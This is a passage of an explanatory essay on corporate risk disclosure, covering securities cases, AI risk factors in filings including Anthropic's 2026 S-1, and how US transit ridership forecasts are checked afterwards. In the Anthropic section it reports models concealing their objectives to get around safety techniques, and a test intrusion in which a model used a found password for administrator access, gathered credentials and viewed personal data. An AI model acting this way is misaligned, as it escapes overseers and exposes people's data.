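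In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed much of the case to continue. It held that describing a risk as only a possibility can mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

The case against Facebook was similar. Its annual report for 2016 warned that other parties could misuse its users' data, but Facebook had known since 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data improperly. The SEC fined Facebook $100 million in 2019 for presenting the risk as hypothetical. Investors sued separately, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit again let part of the case proceed. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments in November 2024 and then dismissed the appeal without deciding it.

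Facebook's best argument was that investors read a risk section to learn about the future. If every "could" implied that the event had never happened, a company would have to search its history for every minor incident before warning of any risk. Another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had accepted similar reasoning in 2015 and treated risk factors as purely forward-looking.

But the argument is much weaker when the company knows that a serious incident has already happened. If a landlord knows the roof has leaked but tells a tenant only that it "could leak", the tenant lacks the best evidence for forecasting future leaks. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so AI developers could face similar disputes in California even before they go public.

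Lawyers usually remedy this by acknowledging past incidents, changing "attackers could breach our systems" to "attackers have breached, and may again breach, our systems". The change helps investors if the company also says what happened, when, and how much damage resulted. Without those details, the new sentence would fit almost any large company and can become boilerplate too.

The litigation also has little effect on how companies describe risks that have never occurred. A company can safely write that such a risk "could" occur, whether it privately puts the chance at 40% or one in a million.

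### AI enters the risk section

US companies have quickly added AI to their risk factors. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in October 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common concern. A larger 2025 study, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, covered more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, and many disclosures were generic or lacked details about how the company would reduce the risk.

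Part of this increase must reflect real change, because far more companies used AI in 2025 than in 2020. But as a warning becomes common, readers learn less from it about any particular company. Suppose that 5% of companies will suffer serious harm from AI next year. At first, 40% of those companies and 10.5% of the others include a warning, which makes 12% overall. The chance that a company with a warning will suffer the harm is

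$$\frac{0.05\times0.40}{0.05\times0.40+0.95\times0.105}\approx 17\%$$

Two years later, 90% of the companies that will suffer harm include a warning, but so do 71% of the others, for a total of 72%. The chance is now

$$\frac{0.05\times0.90}{0.05\times0.90+0.95\times0.71}\approx 6\%$$

which is hardly more than the 5% for an average company. The probabilities of harm are invented, but the totals match the Conference Board's figures. In this example more of the endangered companies gave a warning, and the warnings still became almost useless for discriminating between companies.

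AI developers know the technology best, but even their filings can contain warnings that would apply to any forecast. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February 2026, filed for a share sale that spring. In a risk factor in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX warns that its forecasts of market growth "may prove to be inaccurate".

SpaceX was more informative about Grok. Satter, Wang and Dastin report for Reuters that its filing discussed investigations into the chatbot's sexualised images and warned that the investigations could lead to SpaceX losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". X, by then part of the same company, had not mentioned Grok as a risk in its EU assessment of August 2025. The difference is probably due more to timing than to a better process, since the scandal broke before SpaceX wrote its filing.

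### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic published its IPO filing on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the section is 69,800 words long and would take nearly five hours to read.

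Length alone doesn't show that Anthropic took its duty more seriously. Mills gives 15,600 words for Meta, but Meta went public as Facebook in 2012, and risk sections have grown much longer since. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words without having to cover the risk of its products ending civilisation. Anthropic also had an unusually strong reason to include everything, because the 1995 safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings. Investors who buy shares in an offering can also sue over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them.

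Anthropic discloses that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", alongside warnings about staff, suppliers and data centres. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also reports its warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

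The sentence about existential risk in Anthropic's S-1 begins "Concerns have been raised" and gives no probability or date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions the subject only briefly and in the passive voice. Readers can't tell from this wording whether Anthropic shares the concerns or merely knows about them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been far more precise in public. Nolan cites his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

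That number may not belong in a prospectus, because it is Amodei's personal estimate and not a measurement. But Anthropic could have described the range of estimates among its senior staff and explained why they disagree. Investors would have learned much more from that than from reading that some people are concerned.

In August, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its current models as low. The October warning, which also covers future systems, is consistent with that rating, but the word "could" would also have been consistent with a rating of very low, moderate or high. The risk report puts pressure on Anthropic to defend a judgement that outsiders can criticise, whereas in a share offering it is safest to mention the worst outcome without judging its likelihood.

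Anthropic described incidents that had already happened, including the four intrusions during its cybersecurity tests. According to Mills, in one intrusion a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). After the Alphabet and Facebook cases, a careful lawyer would almost certainly have advised the company to disclose such incidents.

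Anthropic also makes a real prediction in the filing when it writes that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and that it expects future models to show them as well. This is specific and more definite than saying something "could" happen, but it would be hard to prove wrong without a date or a level of ability. Ortutay reports that Amodei gave a deadline in September, when he warned that in six months to a year an AI could have the ability to direct a large group of agents in seizing control of the whole internet. That warning still uses "could", which leaves the probability open.

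A more basic limit is that securities law protects investors. Harm to other people belongs in a prospectus if it might reduce the value of the shares, for example through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. An accident that killed thousands of people but cost the company nothing would not belong there on that basis. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus, on the risks to the public. That would cover losses to people other than investors, but if it were written under the same incentives, it might just be another 90-page list of possible harms.

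Mills reports that Anthropic admits it got one ordinary business forecast wrong, underestimating how much computing power it would need. The company has since committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and warns that it may now have overestimated demand. Investors will be able to see which way it erred by comparing what it has to pay under its contracts with the earnings in its accounts.

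## US transit forecasts that are checked afterwards

US cities that want federal money for a new rail or bus line must forecast how many people will ride it and what it will cost. Cities gain from optimism because forecasts of high ridership and low costs improve their chances of a grant, much as German banks gained from reporting low default risks. But the federal government has published four comparisons of transit forecasts with actual results since 1989, whereas hardly anyone checked environmental predictions afterwards.

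### Four comparisons

Don Pickrell, an economist at the US Department of Transportation, was the first to compare forecasts with results, for the ten federally funded rail projects then in operation. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* reports that every project attracted fewer passengers than forecast, and puts the average error at 65%, apparently as a share of the forecast. On that reading, a line forecast to carry 10,000 passengers a day would have carried about 3,500. Pickrell's *A Desire Named Streetcar* (1992) looks at eight cities where such forecasts had led officials to choose rail over other options, so better forecasts might have produced different transit systems.

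The transit industry reacted badly to the 1989 report. Simon's *Let's Make Forecast and Actual Comparisons Fair* quotes a trade association that questioned the motives behind it. Pickrell writes in *Are They Fulfilling Their Promise?* that the report was meant to explain the errors and recommend improvements.

The Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which awards the grants, has since published three more reviews. The figures below come from the latest, *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021), and use a later passenger count for Pickrell's ten projects.

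| Review | Projects opened | Average ridership as a share of the forecast | Projects within 20% of the ridership forecast | Total cost compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickrell, 1989 | Before 1990 | 42% | 0 of 10 | 105% over |
| FTA, 2003 | 1990–2002 | 67% | 6 of 19 | 14% over |
| FTA, 2007 | 2003–2007 | 72% | 6 of 18 | 15% over |
| FTA, 2020 | 2007–2015 | 92% | 13 of 27 | 2% under |

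The last row makes the improvement in ridership forecasts look larger than it was. The earlier reviews used forecasts for about 20 years ahead, and the FTA extended current trends to estimate ridership in the target year. The 2020 review instead compared opening-year forecasts with passenger surveys taken about two years after opening. It also lists 20-year forecasts for 24 of the projects, and ridership at the time of the surveys averaged 56% of those forecasts.

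Suppose that the target year was still ten years away. To reach 92% of the forecast by then, ridership would have to grow at a yearly rate $g$ such that

$$0.56\times(1+g)^{10}=0.92$$

which gives about 5% a year. Even matching the 72% in the 2007 review would take growth of about 2.5% a year.

A database of 164 US projects provides better evidence of improvement. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?*, found that ridership averaged 52% below forecasts made before 2000 but 22% below those made since. An unexpected fall in transit use after 2012 offset some of the progress. Across both periods, about 70% of the forecasts were too high.

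Pickrell compared final costs with early estimates, while the FTA's later reviews used estimates from when the city signed its grant agreement and engineers knew much more about the project. In the 2020 review, 86% of the estimates from that later stage were within 10% of the final cost, compared with 24% of those from the start of preliminary engineering. Cities had relied on the early estimates to choose which project to build.

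*Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, concludes that ridership forecasts improved less than cost estimates did, and that they did not improve consistently. GAO counts 11% of projects in the 2007 review as within 20% of their ridership forecast, while the FTA counts 33%. By GAO's figures, accuracy fell between the second and third reviews and then rose.

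Recent results are mixed. The American Planning Association's *Ridership Forecasts Should Do More Than Go With the Flow* reports that forecasts for six projects completed between 2015 and 2019 overestimated ridership by an average of 7%. But GAO reports that extensions in Seattle and Charlotte, which opened in 2016 and 2018, carried about 30% fewer passengers than forecast even before the pandemic.

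### What changed between the reviews

Federal officials have had to approve cities' forecasting methods since 1976, but the models were usually too complex to examine in detail. In 1987 Congress created a programme in which outside engineers monitor budgets and schedules, but it did not cover ridership.

In 2003, the FTA introduced Summit, a program meant to calculate the travel time a project would save. Summit also produced detailed reports on the ridership forecast, which gave officials a much better view of the models and exposed many mistakes. One official compared it to "shining a light into a really dark box" in an interview for *Crystal Balls and Black Boxes* (Voulgaris, 2017).

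Since 2001, cities that sign a full grant agreement have had to do a before-and-after study, and Congress wrote this requirement into law in 2005. The city surveys passengers about two years after the line opens, compares ridership, costs and service with the forecasts, and explains the differences. It must also keep its forecasts from each stage of planning, and the data and assumptions behind them.

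Preserving a forecast's assumptions lets reviewers find out why it was wrong. In its 2007 review, the Federal Transit Administration admitted that poor records limited its ability to do this for earlier projects. By 2020 it could report that inaccurate population and employment figures had contributed to half of the 14 ridership errors of more than 20%. In Seattle, the model had left out the time it takes to walk to the station entrances. A city can use a specific finding like that to improve its next forecast much more easily than if it knew only that ridership was 30% below the prediction.

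The 2005 law also required yearly assessments of the contractors who prepare the forecasts. The first, the Federal Transit Administration's *Contractor Performance Assessment Report* (2007), was meant to show cities how good each contractor's information had been. The 2009 report extended the before-and-after studies by identifying who was responsible for each forecast, but only for newer projects, so a contractor would need years to build up a public record.

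In 2013 the FTA stopped requiring 20-year forecasts and asked cities to estimate how many people would use a proposed line if it existed today. It also released STOPS, a standard forecasting model it had tested against ridership on existing lines. Cities no longer have to guess how their populations will grow, but the forecast and the eventual passenger count now describe different years. According to GAO, at least 85% of current projects have used STOPS, but as of 2023 the FTA had not yet evaluated the model's forecasts.

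### Did checking cause the improvement?

The dates don't fit well with the simplest explanation, which is that cities read the before-and-after studies and learned from them. A city that signed an agreement in 2001 had to build the line and then wait two years to survey its passengers, so the first studies could hardly have appeared before about 2007. The Federal Transit Administration's *2010 Before and After Studies of New Starts Projects* (2010) reports that no further studies had come due since the previous year's report.

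Ten of the 27 projects with ridership forecasts in the 2020 review had signed their agreements by 2007. On average, a project's actual ridership was 105% of its forecast for these ten and 84% for the 17 that signed later. The average miss in either direction was about the same, at 26% for the earlier group and 27% for the later one. Forecasters for the later projects could have learned from the studies but did no better, although the fall in transit use may have hidden some improvement.

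Cities may instead have taken more care because they knew that someone would check their forecasts afterwards. The timing allows for this, since the ten earlier projects signed their agreements after the requirement began. But many of them also had their forecasts reviewed with Summit, which the forecasters Voulgaris interviewed described as the turning point. Transfers Magazine cites a 2016 paper by David Schmitt that found a significant improvement among projects opened after 2007, when the first lines with Summit-era forecasts began to open. Reviews with Summit were also a form of checking, but they examined how a forecast worked, before anyone knew the outcome.

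Regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern. If the first ten forecasts were unusually bad by chance, the next group would probably have looked better even if nobody had changed anything. The averages of 42%, 67% and 72% in the first three reviews look a little like this, with one large jump and then not much change. But none of Pickrell's ten projects reached 80% of its forecast. In the next two reviews, 23 of 37 fell short of that level. If that had been the true rate all along, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been

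$$\left(\frac{23}{37}\right)^{10}\approx 0.9\%$$

so bad luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The projects themselves also changed. All ten in Pickrell's study were their city's first modern line of this kind, compared with nine of the 29 in the 2020 review. Yet across the 67 projects Voulgaris compared, local experience had no significant relationship with ridership accuracy. Each extra year of construction added about seven percentage points to the error, and forecasts for commuter rail were about 43 points worse than those for light rail. After allowing for these and other differences, Voulgaris still found that the error shrank by about 2.4 points a year, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

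Better data must have helped too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of checking. The surveys used to check a forecast also show forecasters how people use a new line, and the FTA used the before-and-after studies to calibrate STOPS. This is probably the clearest way outcome checks can improve later forecasts. However, the FTA released STOPS in 2013, after the agreements for all the projects in the 2020 review were signed.

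Checking therefore probably accounts for some of the improvement in forecasts, mostly because models were inspected and forecasters expected scrutiny. There is little evidence so far that publishing the results made later forecasts better.

### Mistakes or lies?

The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg explains optimistic forecasts as "strategic misrepresentation", in which promoters deliberately overstate benefits and understate costs to get their projects approved. He and his colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes for 210 transport projects around the world, 27 of them rail and the rest road. Nine in ten of the rail forecasts were too high, and forecasts had not become more accurate over three decades. He concluded that many of the errors were not honest, because honest errors should be both too high and too low, and should shrink as forecasters learn.

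Critics object that Flyvbjerg measured ridership in the opening year, before people had time to change their habits. He replied that too few projects had data for any common later year. The FTA's two-year wait is a compromise between these positions. Litman (2013), in *Positive Reports on New Transit System Performance*, argues that Pickrell and Flyvbjerg relied on decades-old projects from a period of declining demand, and that newer projects do better.

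Another objection, which Voulgaris attributes to Eliasson and Fosgerau, is that honest forecasts can look biased because the government selects which projects to fund. For example, if four cities each plan a line that will attract 10,000 passengers a day, honest mistakes might lead two to forecast 13,000 and two to forecast 7,000. If the government funds only projects with a forecast above 10,000, it will build the first two lines and later find that both forecasts were 30% too high. The two low forecasts would have balanced these errors, but nobody can check them because those lines were never built.

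Selection could also explain some of the improvement. If funders give less weight to predicted ridership, they are less likely to pick the projects with the most inflated forecasts, and the average error falls without anyone forecasting better.

Forecasters can also bias their forecasts without lying. According to Transfers Magazine, they tend to look for errors when a result is disappointing but may accept a surprisingly good one. Suppose the correct forecast is 10,000, and half of a team's mistakes raise it to 12,000 while the other half lower it to 8,000. If the team corrects only the mistakes that lower it, its forecasts will average 11,000.

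Still, the interviews contain plenty of support for Flyvbjerg. One consultant told Voulgaris that some clients wanted a forecast high enough to justify a project they had already chosen. Another said, "You never want to be perceived as the guy who killed a project". Some consultants resisted this pressure. One told a city hoping for thousands of rail passengers that it should expect no more than 400 or 500, and advised it to build up its bus service first.

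*Trust in forecasts?*, an article on 67 projects, found no significant relationship between the federal share of funding and the accuracy of ridership forecasts. If cities exaggerate to win federal money, as Flyvbjerg argues, forecasts should be worse where that share is larger. The finding is weak evidence against him, though, because a city that needs even a small grant to go ahead may have a strong reason to exaggerate.

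Voulgaris (2020), in *What Is a Forecast for?*, interprets the 13 interviews as suggesting that forecasters became more motivated to be accurate because their methods became more transparent, local leaders used the forecasts more in their own decisions, and the forecasts had less influence on federal funding. The last reason fits the evidence from German banks.

Cost estimates have an extra safeguard. Once a city has signed its grant agreement, it must pay for any overrun without more federal money, so it has good reason to allow for surprises. It faces no equivalent penalty if fewer passengers turn up than forecast, which may be one reason cost estimates improved more than ridership forecasts.

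Publishing past errors may even encourage exaggeration. Voulgaris points out that it can embarrass a city whose forecast was far too high, but it also shows other cities that such forecasts win grants. An honest city that expects its rivals to inflate their forecasts may feel it has to do the same.

### What made the checks possible

The FTA could check these forecasts because passengers are easy to count and each forecast applied to a particular year. The four reviews covered 81 similar projects, so the agency could look for patterns instead of arguing about a single failure. Because cities and their consultants come back for more grants, the FTA can also demand records as a condition of funding and use what it learns when it reviews the next application.

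A regulator could count the harm from a rare AI catastrophe, set a deadline and require new forecasts every year, but it would see too few catastrophes to judge the forecasts. If the true risk were 0.1% a year for each developer, the chance of seeing no catastrophe across 100 independent yearly forecasts would be about 90%. If the risk were 1%, the chance would still be about 37%. Ten developers would take ten years to produce those 100 forecasts, and the regulator might still be unable to tell which risk was closer to the truth.

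More of the conditions are met for forecasts of intermediate events, such as a model reaching a capability level. The EU's tier-timeline estimates concern a future date, cover several companies and risks, and go to a regulator that sees every update. It should also be possible to check them sooner than railway forecasts, which may take ten years to be proved right or wrong.

Forecasts about AI would be harder to check than transit forecasts. Everyone can agree on what a passenger is, but AI companies define their own capability levels and usually decide when a model has reached one. The FTA has cities present their forecasts and survey results in identical tables, with the same categories of trip and passenger. An AI regulator could require companies to report their estimates and later test results in one format.
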